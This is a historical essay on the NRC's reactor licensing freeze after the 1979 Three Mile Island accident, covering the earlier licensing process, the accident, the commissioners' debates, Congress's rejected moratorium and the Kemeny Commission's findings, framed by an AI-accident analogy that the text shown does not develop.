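# The US Nuclear Licensing Pause After Three Mile Island, and What a Comparable AI Accident Might Trigger

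## How reactors were licensed and opposed before March 1979

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station in the Susquehanna River, about ten miles south of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the core of its second reactor, TMI-2, lost cooling water and partly melted. The accident remains the worst in the history of US commercial nuclear power, though it did not release enough radiation to put the surrounding towns in serious danger. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the five-member federal agency that has licensed civilian reactors since 1975, stopped issuing new reactor licenses for a time, rewrote its safety requirements and applied many of them to plants already built or under construction. The episode is a well-documented case of one accident changing how a whole industry was regulated, so it may help show what a serious AI accident could set off.

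Much of what followed the accident depended on conditions that predated it. The law let a utility build a reactor before the government had settled every safety question. Opponents could formally take part in licensing, and orders for new reactors had already collapsed.

### Two licenses for one reactor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, the job of both promoting and regulating the industry. A utility needed a construction permit to build a plant, then an operating license to load fuel and run it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, trace this two-step arrangement to the state of the technology in the 1950s. No reactor design was yet proven, so the AEC could not write universal standards and judged each application individually. It granted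 construction permits without final technical data if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the chosen site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public", and it worked on the remaining questions during construction. AEC officials knew this approach was open to dispute but saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly. As a result, the last safety review came after the utility had already spent most of the money for the plant.

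*Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004) describes how the NRC licensed reactors. Its staff reviewed a utility's application and often sent it back for more information. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside reactor experts, reviewed it separately, as did other federal agencies with an interest in the plant. A licensing board of one administrative law expert and two technical members then held a public hearing. If the board approved, the utility could build unless the commissioners chose to take up the case themselves. Years later, the utility went through a second, more detailed review for the operating license, but this time a hearing took place only if someone with an interest in the plant asked for one. The NRC could also grant a low-power license first, which allowed the operator only to load fuel and test at a small fraction of full power.

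A utility could sometimes break ground before receiving a construction permit. Under 10 CFR 50.10(e), the NRC could grant a limited work authorization for site preparation or, in a second form, for foundation work. By 30 November 1978, the agency had granted 27 authorizations for site preparation and 11 for foundation work, according to its *Program Summary Report*. Environmental Law Reporter's *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative* (1978), a commentary on a licensing bill, objected that spending up to $100 million on such early work would weigh in the applicant's favor if the case for a license was close.

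According to the same commentary, a new plant then took ten to twelve years. The utility spent about two years on planning, the NRC spent two or more on the construction permit, and construction took about six. The operating license review overlapped with the later part of construction, so it normally added little time, but it could add a great deal if new questions came up near the end.

### Boards and intervenors

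An intervenor was a citizen group, a state or another party that a licensing board had admitted to a hearing, usually to oppose the license or attach conditions to it. Intervenors had most of the rights of a party at a trial, including the rights to demand documents from the utility, call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. The board had to base its decision on the hearing record. Intervenors received no public money. In 1974 the Senate voted to help pay their costs, but Representative Chet Holifield, a long-standing supporter of nuclear power, had the provision removed, and the NRC later declined to set up its own program. Many intervenors could not afford experts, so they relied more on cross-examination using the utility's own documents.

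Few reactor licensing hearings were seriously contested at first. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, count one contested hearing with a major intervention in 1966 and nine in 1970. Over the same four years, the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months to 37. This was partly because of interventions, but also because the agency's caseload had grown sixfold while its staff had grown by half, and because the proposed reactors were much larger than any then running.

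Under the NRC's "immediate effectiveness" rule, section 2.764 of its rules of practice, a board's decision in favor of a utility took effect at once. The staff could issue the permit or license while opponents appealed to an appeal board and then to the commissioners. An opponent could therefore win an appeal against a plant that was already half built or running. The construction of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire exposed this problem, and the commissioners ordered a study of the rule. Walske (1979), writing to the NRC on 30 January as president of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's main association, urged the study group to keep the rule. He argued that a favorable decision ordinarily came only after the staff had completed long safety and environmental reviews and a board had held its hearing. The question was still open when the accident happened two months later.

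TMI-2 had gone through this process without much trouble. Its owners first applied in April 1968 for a site in New Jersey, then moved the project to Pennsylvania the next year, largely to avoid labor problems. Nobody opposed the plant at the construction permit hearing in Middletown, the nearest sizable town. At the operating license stage, two local groups intervened and argued, among other things, that the evacuation plans were "inadequate and unworkable". The NRC staff replied that people in the path of a radioactive plume could move five miles out within three to six hours. The board accepted this, and the NRC issued the license on 8 February 1978.

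The intervenors appealed, mainly over the risk of a crash by aircraft using Harrisburg's airport, three miles away. In 1978 the appeal board agreed to hear more evidence on this risk but refused to suspend operation in the meantime, and the commissioners upheld its decision in September. The reactor entered commercial service on 30 December with the question unresolved, though the evacuation plans later proved much more important than the aircraft risk.

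The industry blamed intervenors and regulators for its long lead times, which by Walker's account grew from about seven years in 1967 to ten or eleven by the end of the 1970s. Government studies mostly contradicted this. The Congressional Budget Office concluded in 1979 that private-sector events or decisions caused about 80 percent of the delay reported for reactors under construction, and Environmental Law Reporter cites government studies that attributed as little as 15 percent to regulation and licensing. Strikes, late equipment and trouble raising money accounted for much of the rest. The 80 percent figure leaves out the longer wait for permission to start building, where the agency's part was larger.

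Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter all sent Congress bills to shorten the licensing process, but none passed. Carter's 1978 bill would have allowed a combined permit and license, along with advance approval of sites and standard designs.

### Problems left for later

Some safety problems were common to many reactors, and the NRC called these "generic". Treating them apart from individual licenses had a practical benefit, because one technical inquiry could settle a question that dozens of boards would otherwise hear repeatedly. But the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that once the NRC had called a problem generic, it could finish licensing a plant without solving that problem. The plant could then run for a long time with known problems unresolved and two NRC offices sharing responsibility for it. TMI-2 was in this position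 when the accident happened, 13 months after it received its license.

If the agency later found an answer, it had to decide whether to impose it on existing plants, a step called backfitting. The AEC had adopted a backfitting rule in 1970, 10 CFR 50.109, which covered changes to a plant's structures, systems or components after its construction permit was issued. The agency could order a backfit only if it found that the change would provide substantial additional protection that was required for public health and safety or national security. The rule did not require the agency to compare the change's cost with its benefit. It also did not guarantee that the requirements in force when a utility received its construction permit would still apply when it sought an operating license. The owner therefore bore the risk that requirements would change. That risk was greatest for a nearly complete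 plant, where a change could mean tearing out finished work.

### The halt of 1976

The NRC had stopped licensing once before, over an issue common to all reactors. Federal law requires an agency to assess the environmental effects of a major decision before making it. In 1974 the AEC wrote a single rule to cover the effects of reprocessing spent fuel and disposing of radioactive waste, with a table of standard values that applied to every reactor. On 21 July 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the NRC in two cases. It held that the rule lacked adequate support on reprocessing and waste, and that the agency could not license a plant without a proper analysis of both. Because every application relied on the table, they all now lacked that analysis.

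The NRC (1976) announced in a policy statement on 13 August that it would temporarily stop issuing full-power operating licenses, construction permits and limited work authorizations. Two plants had been about to receive operating licenses and two more would have reached that stage within four months. Decisions on construction permits for five others had been due by the end of the year. The staff and the boards were to continue work on every application up to the point of licensing, so that unfinished reviews would not pile up during the halt.

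The NRC exempted fuel loading and low-power testing, reasoning that these steps might not need a full environmental impact statement. The same day, its staff licensed Calvert Cliffs 2 in Maryland and Salem 1 in New Jersey to load fuel and test at no more than 1 percent of power. Existing licenses stayed in force. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental law group that had brought one of the cases, petitioned the NRC to suspend licenses and permits already granted unless their holders could show, among other things, that the region's power supply depended on the plant. The NRC put the petition out for public comment.

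Because the court had identified what was missing, the NRC could plan an end to the halt. It expected a new staff analysis by about 30 September and an interim rule perhaps by December, and it thought the analysis was very unlikely to require changes to the plants. The NRC's later list of licensed reactors shows full-power licenses for Brunswick 1, in North Carolina, and Calvert Cliffs 2 in November 1976 and for Salem 1 on 1 December, so the interruption lasted roughly three months for finished plants. Construction permits took longer. Among the plants still under construction two years later, none held a permit dated between July 1976 and March 1977. In 1978 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court and held that judges could not ordinarily impose stricter procedures on the NRC than the statutes did.

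### The opposition before the accident

Organized opposition to reactors began with objections to particular sites. In the early 1960s, local protests helped end plans for plants in New York City and at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California. National groups became involved as reactors grew in number and size. In 1974 the board of the Sierra Club, which had 140,000 members, voted for a moratorium on nuclear power after years of internal argument. The NRDC had about 15,000 members by 1976 and worked mainly through lawsuits. The Union of Concerned Scientists had only two or three hundred members, but Walker judges it perhaps the most influential of these groups. It challenged the AEC over the emergency systems meant to cool an overheating core, and in 1972 it recruited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who became the country's best-known critic of nuclear power.

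These groups wanted different things. Nader called for an end to construction and the fastest possible shutdown of working plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists asked for tight restrictions and a gradual phase-out, and when one of its leaders said so at Nader's "Critical Mass '74" conference, the audience groaned. Others wanted only better safety programs. The groups gained some credibility in early 1976, when three General Electric engineers and an NRC project manager, Robert Pollard, resigned within weeks of one another and made their doubts about safety public. An NRC investigation concluded that the staff had considered Pollard's concerns and disagreed with them.

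Protests at reactor sites grew more confrontational in 1977. That May, about 2,000 people occupied the Seabrook construction site, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them. Opponents in several other states copied the tactic.

Opponents of nuclear power mostly lost at the ballot box. In June 1976 Californians voted two to one against Proposition 15, which could in time have closed the state's reactors. Voters in six other states turned down restrictions that November, also by wide margins. Two states did adopt restrictions. California's legislature passed a milder law in 1976 that barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste. In Montana, which had no reactors, 63 percent of voters approved sharp restrictions in 1978.

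Opinion polls from these years show that most Americans supported nuclear power, but many were uneasy about it. A Harris survey in August 1975 found 63 percent in favor of building more nuclear plants, 19 percent against and 18 percent unsure. In the same year, 39 percent told Harris that a failure at a plant could cause a "massive nuclear explosion", which is physically impossible with the fuel these reactors use. A Gallup poll in June 1976 found that 71 percent thought it important to build more plants, but 40 percent wanted existing ones to cut back until stricter safety rules were in place, so some people evidently held both views. Public support could last as long as nothing serious happened, but a large minority already favored the kind of restriction that an accident would make more attractive.

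The movement's largest effects came through the courts. In 1971 an appeals court ruled for opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant and required the AEC to carry out full environmental reviews. Longstreth and colleagues estimated that the decision added about two years to every licensing case then pending. The 1976 halt was the second such success. Pressure from critics also helped break up the AEC, which Congress replaced in 1975 with the NRC and a separate agency for energy research. But opponents had not won a lasting national moratorium, and the NRC kept issuing licenses. This was latent opposition, meaning objection that exists before an accident but has not yet stopped the technology. It had lawyers, experienced witnesses and a place in the hearings, but very little support around Three Mile Island itself. In a 1974 survey by the plant's owner, 55 percent of respondents in eastern and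 central Pennsylvania approved of having a nuclear plant in their area.

### The industry at the start of 1979

Utilities had bought reactors in large numbers for a decade. They ordered 68 between 1966 and 1968. After a pause, they ordered 23 in 1971, 39 in 1972 and a record 44 in 1973. Early in 1973, the AEC forecast that the country would have more than 1,000 reactors by 2000.

Orders for new reactors then fell, and utilities placed only 11 between 1975 and 1978. Walker attributes the fall to the energy crisis that began in late 1973. Rising fuel prices drained the utilities' finances, inflation raised the cost of borrowing, and a weak economy held demand for electricity well below what planners had expected. Coal projects suffered too, but nuclear projects suffered more because utilities must spend a larger share of a nuclear plant's cost before it produces any electricity. By September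 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of the 191 reactors then planned or under construction. By November 1975 they had delayed 122 and canceled 9. The government lowered its forecast for 2000 to at most 500 plants, and perhaps only 200. In March 1978 *Business Week* wrote that the industry might collapse within ten years, so the decline after the accident had at least one cause that predated it.

Many reactors were nevertheless under construction. On 30 November 1978 the NRC counted 70 reactors with operating licenses and 90 with construction permits. Another 34 were under review for a permit, though utilities had postponed seven of these indefinitely and the NRC had suspended its review of two more. A further 17 had only been ordered or announced. The reactors with construction permits mattered most in the licensing pause that followed, because their owners had already committed the money but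 still needed operating licenses. The NRC expected to issue six operating licenses in the fiscal year ending in September 1979 and eight the following year.

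## The accident and the start of the pause, March to November 1979

TMI-2 was a pressurized water reactor. Pumps pushed water through the core under high pressure, which kept the water from boiling. This water carried the core's heat to two steam generators, where the heat boiled a separate supply of water, called feedwater, to make steam for the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, while workers were trying to clear a blockage in the feedwater system, the feedwater pumps shut down. The steam generators could no longer remove enough heat, and the pressure around the core rose.

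The designers had planned for this fault. Within seconds a relief valve opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut down automatically. Its fuel went on producing heat from radioactive decay, so it still needed cooling. Backup feedwater pumps started, but two valves in their lines were closed, probably since a test two days earlier, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. The relief valve did more damage because it stuck open when it should have closed after about ten seconds. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

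The emergency cooling system started about two minutes into the accident and pumped roughly 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor. Within a few minutes the operators turned off one of its pumps and cut the flow from another to a trickle. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls pressure. That level was rising, and they had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. But the leaking relief valve was on top of the pressurizer, and steam forming around the core was pushing water up toward it, so the gauge showed plenty of water even though the reactor was losing it.

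After about 100 minutes the operators turned off the last of the main coolant pumps, which were shaking badly because of steam in the water. The water level then fell below the top of the core, and the exposed fuel overheated. The metal around the fuel reacted with steam and gave off hydrogen, some of which burned inside the containment building that afternoon. The crew blocked the leak at 6:22 a.m. and restored steady cooling that evening. Officials in 1979 knew that the core was badly damaged, but not how much of it had melted. When engineers were able to inspect the inside of the vessel in the mid-1980s, they found that about half the core had melted and that some 20 tons of molten material had reached the bottom of the vessel without breaking through the steel.

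### A small release and a large evacuation

Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The release consisted mainly of xenon and krypton, gases that disperse quickly and do not build up in the body, with a very small amount of radioactive iodine. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, estimated that the two million people within 50 miles received an average dose of about 1 millirem, and that the highest dose to anyone off the site was about 70 millirem. Natural background radiation in the area is roughly 100 millirem a year. The commission expected these doses to cause less than one additional cancer death. It judged that the main health effect was mental stress, which was severe for some people but mostly short-lived.

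Later cancer studies have mostly supported that estimate, with one exception. Researchers at Columbia University found no convincing link between the releases and cancer through 1985. A team at the University of North Carolina reanalyzed the same data in 1997 and argued that lung cancer and leukemia had risen with exposure, which would imply much larger doses than anyone had measured. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh tracked deaths through 1998 among about 32,000 people who had lived within five miles of the plant and found no consistent evidence that radiation had increased deaths from cancer.

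Public alarm was greatest on 30 March, two days after the accident began. That morning a helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above the plant during a gas release. NRC officials near Washington mistook this for a dose that people on the ground might receive and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh first advised everyone within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left, far more than the advice covered. Over the weekend, NRC experts also feared that hydrogen in the reactor vessel might explode, until they concluded that the vessel held too little oxygen. The counties had plans to evacuate the area within five miles of the plant, and now had to improvise plans for twenty.

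### A freeze that began with the staff

The NRC stopped licensing reactors before its five commissioners had formally decided to. The freeze began in the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, whose director, Harold Denton, signed reactor licenses and had led the agency's team at the site. Denton described the freeze to the commissioners on 21 May and again at a 30 May meeting, whose unofficial transcript is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion of Options Regarding Deferral of Licenses* (1979). By then he had moved about 70 of his professional staff to accident work, and perhaps 100 people across the agency were doing it. Between 15 and 20 were supporting the work at Three Mile Island, and about 40 were writing instructions to operating plants and checking the replies. A "lessons learned" task force was to recommend what the NRC should do differently at new plants.

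Too few reviewers remained for the ordinary caseload. Denton kept the remaining reviewers on the plants closest to completion, though even these would get no license until the task force had reported. He proposed suspending work for about six months on roughly a dozen newer operating license applications and some construction permit applications.

In reply to a 4 May letter requesting a moratorium on licensing one plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote that it would issue no new reactor licenses until it had finished evaluating the accident. A great deal of investment depended on that evaluation. In a speech after the accident, the NRC said that 37 reactors with construction permits were already under review for operating licenses.

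Seven plants were close to needing a license: Salem 2 in New Jersey, North Anna 2 in Virginia, Diablo Canyon 1 in California, Sequoyah in Tennessee, McGuire in North Carolina, Zimmer in Ohio and LaSalle in Illinois. Salem 2 was the most urgent. Its owner had finished building it, nobody had asked for a hearing, and the NRC staff had about ten minor points left to settle. Without the accident, it could probably have loaded fuel around the end of June. Denton thought it might now lose three months. The NRC would need a month to write to the owner about the lessons of the accident, the owner a month to answer, and the staff a month to review the answer. He expected the plants further from licensing to lose at most six months. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky pointed out that both delays would grow if the staff found more lessons.

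The freeze happened both because Denton did not want to license a plant until he knew what the accident implied for it and because he lacked the people to review the others. Money and recruitment could have fixed the shortage alone. Denton estimated that about 100 more people with the right skills would put the suspended reviews back on schedule. But instrument and control engineers were hard to find, and most outside experts had worked for the companies that the NRC regulated. The national laboratories were the most likely source of help. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, reported that people in Congress were pressing the agency to limit the effect on its other work, and that the appropriations staff were willing to help.

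### The legal options

The immediate effectiveness rule in section 2.764 was a possible legal obstacle to Denton's freeze, because on its face it required him to issue a license within ten days of a board's favorable decision. The commissioners asked their General Counsel, Leonard Bickwit, how they could maintain the freeze despite the rule. On 29 May, Bickwit (1979) concluded in *Options for Placing Limitations on Reactor Licensing* that the rule mattered little for operating licenses, because in those cases a board decided mainly the disputed points and Denton still had to settle everything else before issuing a license.

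The rule did apply to construction permits, but the staff had ways around it. They could delay their evidence, ask a board to reopen its record, or seek a stay of the board's decision. They could also issue a permit while ordering its holder to show why the NRC should not revoke it. In case these methods failed, Bickwit listed six ways the commissioners could make the freeze formal.

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
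|---|---|---|
| Internal directive to Denton | Quick, easy to change and not open to court review | Could not remove a right that an existing rule gave to applicants |
| General policy statement | Public and formal | Could not remove that right either |
| Suspension of section 2.764 | Ended any duty to issue a license and allowed licensing to resume without a new rule | Did not explain the NRC's policy |
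| New rule imposing a freeze | Ended the duty and explained the policy | A quick repeal carried a small risk of litigation |
| Orders in individual cases | Blocked each license directly | Piecemeal, and could restrict the commissioners' talks with staff and utilities |
| Instructions to boards not to decide | Simple | Doubtful in law, and would delay appeals on unrelated points |

Bickwit recommended issuing a policy statement and suspending section 2.764. The statement would tell everyone what the NRC was doing, and the suspension would prevent a board's decision from forcing the NRC to issue a license. He noted that the 1976 halt had relied on a policy statement alone and that nobody had challenged it.

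He saw four choices for the longer term. The commissioners could adopt no formal policy and trust the staff. They could freeze all licensing, either for a set period or until further notice. They could let licensing resume once the staff had made particular safety findings, or they could require that they make those findings themselves. A set period would give the utilities a date to plan around, but the NRC did not know how long its analysis would take, and extending the freeze would hurt anyone who had relied on the date.

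Bickwit also asked whether construction should stop. The commissioners could halt all of it, halt only work on parts of plants that might need a new design, or let the utilities continue at their own risk, as before. The NRC ordered no general halt, so utilities kept spending money on plants whose final requirements nobody yet knew.

### What the commissioners argued

Four of the five commissioners attended the meeting on 30 May. The fifth, John Ahearne, had earlier asked Bickwit whether the NRC could make both new and existing operating licenses depend on an approved emergency plan. The four at the meeting agreed that the accident would require some changes at the nearly finished plants. They disagreed about how far to delay licensing for those changes and how much to announce in advance.

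Hendrie wanted to treat the seven plants case by case. He argued that they were complete "with, in essence, the public's money in them", so they were more like operating reactors than applications that existed only on paper. If Salem 1 could keep operating while its owner made a long-term change, he saw little reason to keep the almost identical Salem 2 idle until the same change was made there. He was willing to slow the process for reactors at an earlier stage. But he thought new lessons would keep emerging for months or years, and the NRC would never license anything if it waited for all of them. He complained that he had received a paper that listed six ways to stop licensing but no way to get on with the agency's job.

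Denton answered that a plant was easier to change before it ran. His staff were already considering a gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, a way to vent gas from the cooling system and a more reliable relief valve. Once a reactor had operated, workers would have to make such changes in radioactive surroundings. Hendrie accepted this for work close to the reactor but wanted to weigh the benefit against the cost. The agency had elsewhere used $1,000 as a high estimate of the value of avoiding one rem of exposure. Keeping a finished plant idle for months to spare its workers a total of one rem would cost far more than that.

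Peter Bradford was more cautious. He would not issue a license until the NRC could state clearly why the lessons of the accident no longer applied to that plant. Richard Kennedy replied that this could take several years. Bradford then explained that he meant a threshold for licensing, and he accepted that other lessons might follow later. He wanted to hold back any plant if operating it would make a likely change much harder. He also wanted to warn the boards about subjects that the staff were still studying or on which the commissioners might change their own policy.

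Emergency planning was his main example. If the NRC decided that no reactor could start without an approved plan for the surrounding area, testimony that a board had excluded as irrelevant might become essential. Everyone would then have to bring back their witnesses. Hendrie conceded the risk but thought some repetition was unavoidable.

Gilinsky cared most about clarity. Utilities had complained for years about uncertainty, and he did not want them to have to guess what the agency was planning. He considered the staff shortage a smaller problem than whether licenses now required different conditions, and he wanted the commissioners to decide that question. Until they did, he argued, the NRC should issue no license without their approval. The boards acted on the commissioners' behalf, so it made little sense for them to work toward decisions the commissioners did not intend to carry out.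 Bradford had avoided the word "moratorium".

Kennedy doubted that the boards needed special instructions. They already knew of the accident and could reopen a case if necessary, and the staff had a duty to send them new information. Denton largely agreed that a license was unlikely to slip through. At Diablo Canyon, for example, the staff had asked the board to put off ruling on intervenors' motion to reopen the record. At Zimmer, the board had agreed to postpone hearings on emergency planning and other subjects that the accident might affect, while continuing with the rest. Kennedy called the general discussion "theology" and wanted to know what the plants needed.

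The commissioners took no vote. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1979), the follow-up memorandum by the NRC's secretary, recorded two requests. Bickwit was to draft a policy statement by 13 June covering general principles and the seven plants, and the staff were to plan how to replace the people who had moved to accident work.

### From no consensus to a unanimous vote

Bickwit reread the transcript to find out what the commissioners wanted but found no consensus, as he told them in *Policy Statement on Licensing*. He therefore wrote a draft that could fit either of two approaches. Under both, the NRC would wait for the task force's report and then sort the issues by urgency. Some might require immediate correction or a shutdown at running plants. Others would have to be settled before any new license was issued, and some need not delay a license at all. Meanwhile, the boards would give priority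 to questions that the accident was unlikely to affect.

The two approaches differed by one bracketed sentence. If the commissioners kept it, as Gilinsky wanted, the agency would issue no new limited work authorization, construction permit or full-power operating license "except by action of the Commission itself". Without it, the commissioners would give general guidance and let the staff decide whether to hold back a particular license.

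The formal decision came on 4 October, more than six months after the accident. Chilk (1979), in *Discussion of Procedures for Commission Review of License Applications*, recorded that the commissioners approved an interim policy statement by five votes to none. Under it, no new license could be issued unless the commissioners themselves acted, and the boards could not issue decisions that authorized one. Boards and appeal boards could still rule on parts of a case, and the staff could still review applications and present evidence wherever they felt ready. Several utilities had petitioned the NRC to restart their proceedings, and the commissioners made those petitions subject to the new statement.

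The vote gave Gilinsky the control over licenses that he had asked for in May and left Hendrie and Kennedy free to support individual plants later. Commissioners who had disagreed so openly may have been able to vote the same way because nobody had to accept a long ban or a particular set of new requirements.

The NRC published a fuller policy statement in the *Federal Register* on 9 November (44 FR 65050). By then the Kemeny Commission had issued its report, but its members had failed to agree on a moratorium. As Bickwit had recommended in May, the NRC both suspended section 2.764 and explained how it would handle licensing cases. Boards could again decide whole cases, but a decision in favor of a construction permit, limited work authorization or operating license would not take effect until the commissioners had considered it. The commissioners also warned that a plant might comply with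 every existing rule and still not qualify for a license, because the rules might change.

The expected length of the pause had also grown since the spring. In May, Denton had spoken of a three-month pause for Salem 2. That autumn, according to TIME's *Nuclear Freeze*, the NRC announced that licensing would stay frozen for at least another six months and perhaps two years.

### Why Congress did not impose a ban

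In May the House Interior Committee voted 23 to 7 for a six-month moratorium on construction permits, over the opposition of its chairman, Morris Udall. Edward Markey of Massachusetts sponsored the measure as an amendment to the bill authorizing the NRC's funds. It would have held up six reactors in four states, according to *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants* (1979), a report from Washington in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The committee also voted to keep new reactors from operating until the federal government had approved emergency plans for the areas around them, which could have affected seven plants due for licensing that year.

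Thomas O'Neill, the Speaker of the House, expected the full House to accept both measures. A spokesman for Boston Edison, the main owner of the planned Pilgrim 2 reactor, called the moratorium on construction permits "silly" and said it would do nothing for safety. Both chambers rejected a moratorium, the Senate by 57 votes to 34 and the House by 254 to 135.

Yet the NRC's freeze went further than the moratorium that Congress refused to pass. Markey's proposal covered only construction permits and would have ended after six months. The NRC was also withholding operating licenses, and its freeze had no fixed end.

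The main reason for this difference is that a license required someone to act. The law allowed the NRC to issue one only after making certain findings about safety, and Bickwit reminded the commissioners on 30 May that the burden of proof lay with the party seeking the license. If Denton was not ready to make the findings, the reactor stayed shut. He did not have to prove that it was dangerous, and nobody had to vote for a freeze, so the commissioners' failure to agree during the summer prolonged it. A statutory ban needed a majority in both houses and the president's signature. Disagreement in Congress prevented one because members who were unsure could vote no and leave the law as it was.

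The freeze may also have made a ban seem less necessary. A member could vote against Markey knowing that the NRC was not about to license another reactor, though the vote totals alone cannot show how many members reasoned this way. Utilities had little prospect of forcing the NRC to resume licensing. A court might have ordered the agency to stop delaying, but a utility would have had to request that order while the agency was still investigating a serious accident.

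The agency was free to start the freeze on new licenses itself, so it could also end it without asking Congress. Opponents of nuclear power had not won a law that would keep the freeze in place once the commissioners were satisfied.

### Reactors that were already running

The NRC could close an operating reactor immediately only if it made a specific finding that safety required it. The lack of certainty that kept Salem 2 from starting was therefore not enough to shut down Salem 1, which was already operating.

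The agency did act against the plants most like TMI-2. Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, had supplied seven others licensed to operate at five sites. In late April the NRC staff concluded that these needed changes before they could continue to run. The owners agreed to shut down any that were still operating, though the three Oconee reactors in South Carolina would shut down one at a time. The NRC formalized the agreements in orders in May. The owners had to make their backup feedwater systems more reliable, make the reactors shut down automatically if they lost their main feedwater, and give their operators more training. Most of the reactors were running again by the summer.

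TMI-1, the undamaged reactor next to TMI-2, stayed closed much longer. It had been out of service for refueling at the time of the accident. According to TMIA's *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by a local group critical of the plant, the NRC ordered on 2 July that it remain shut until there was assurance it could run safely. On 9 August the agency set up a licensing board to hold hearings on the question, which came to focus largely on the owner's management, finances and technical resources. The reactor did not restart until 1985.

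Opponents wanted the NRC to go much further. On 29 March, the day after the accident, the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power, a Pennsylvania group, petitioned it to suspend the license of every pressurized water reactor in the country. The group cited an NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.46, which required each reactor's emergency cooling to keep the fuel below set temperatures even if the largest cooling pipe broke completely. The accident had begun with something much less severe than such a break, yet some of the fuel had melted. The group concluded that the safety analyses behind all the licenses were invalid.

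Inspections years later confirmed that the petitioners were right about the melting. Their conclusion about the cooling equipment was weaker, because the emergency pumps had worked until the operators cut back the flow. But the accident had exposed a gap in the analyses, which took little account of operators misreading the plant and turning off its safety systems. Analyses of reactors from manufacturers other than Babcock & Wilcox had the same gap.

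The petition was handled with little urgency. Denton's letter to the group, *Suspension of All Operating Licenses* (1979), acknowledged the request on 23 November, almost eight months after the petition, and promised a decision "within a reasonable time".

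## What the Kemeny Commission found and what was done with it

The NRC was investigating the accident and would not resume licensing until it understood what had happened. On 11 April 1979, two weeks after the accident, President Carter set up a separate commission of twelve outsiders to find the causes and recommend changes. They had six months from their first meeting. Their chairman, John Kemeny, was a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College.

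Two of the other members were nuclear specialists. Thomas Pigford headed the nuclear engineering department at Berkeley, and Theodore Taylor was a physicist who had designed nuclear weapons. Bruce Babbitt was governor of Arizona, and Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware, ran the National Audubon Society, a conservation group. Patrick Haggerty had led Texas Instruments, Lloyd McBride led the steelworkers' union, and Harry McPherson was a Washington lawyer. Paul Marks, a physician, and Carolyn Lewis, who taught journalism, both worked at Columbia University. Cora Marrett was a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. The twelfth member, Anne Trunk, lived in Middletown, near the plant.

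Congress gave the commission the power to subpoena witnesses and question them under oath. Its staff took more than 150 formal depositions, interviewed many other people and collected enough documents to fill about 300 feet of shelves. The commission delivered its report at the end of October, and several members added their own statements. *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* complained that the schedule had left little time to check the staff reports behind the findings, some of which were still unfinished. It also noted that the inquiry was narrow. The members had studied TMI-2, possible variations on its accident and, to a limited extent, similar events elsewhere, but had not tried to decide how safe a reactor should be or whether the country had better sources of energy.

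### Training, control rooms and a missed warning

The commission blamed the accident mainly on "people-related problems and not equipment problems", according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. Those problems involved managers, trainers and regulators as well as the operators on duty. The NRC's inspection office had taken a narrower view, concluding that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their written procedures for a loss of coolant. The commission replied that for more than two hours the operators did not know they were losing coolant, so they had no reason to use those procedures. It also found the procedures inconsistent and misleading.

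Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, had trained its operators to the standards the NRC required, which the commission called "shallow". According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the courses taught little about the fundamentals of how a reactor works, the instructors had no more formal education than their students, and the NRC set no minimum education for the job. The operators at Three Mile Island had scored above the national average in the NRC's examinations, so the problem was probably not confined to one utility. The company also had many failings of its own. At TMI-1, for example, boron deposits more than a foot long hung from the valves. The NRC proposed to fine Metropolitan Edison $155,000, the most the law allowed.

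The control room had made the operators' work harder. People in the NRC and in industry groups already knew that outdated control rooms could seriously handicap a crew in an accident, but the agency kept licensing plants with similar control rooms. The Kemeny Commission's *Commission Findings* also say that the NRC considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975. The requirement stalled after the Atomic Industrial Forum objected, partly because the instruments would cover accidents more severe than the plants had to be designed for. Pigford doubted that the delay had mattered. He argued that the instruments at TMI-2 could measure what the crew needed, but the control room displayed only part of their range.

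The commission's best evidence that organizations were at fault came from another plant. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Ohio. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rise and cut off the emergency cooling, as the crew at Three Mile Island would do eighteen months later. Davis-Besse was running at low power, and its core was not damaged. Thirteen months before the accident at TMI-2, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned the company that the same mistake could have very serious results under other conditions. He asked for clear instructions to operators, but the company sent out no new ones.

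The NRC did little better with the information. It published an account of the event under the heading "valve malfunction" and did not mention that the operators had interrupted the cooling. In 1978 one of its inspectors raised the operators' action inside the agency but made no progress for about five months. He then went directly to two NRC commissioners, who met him one week before the accident and thought his complaint serious enough to pursue.

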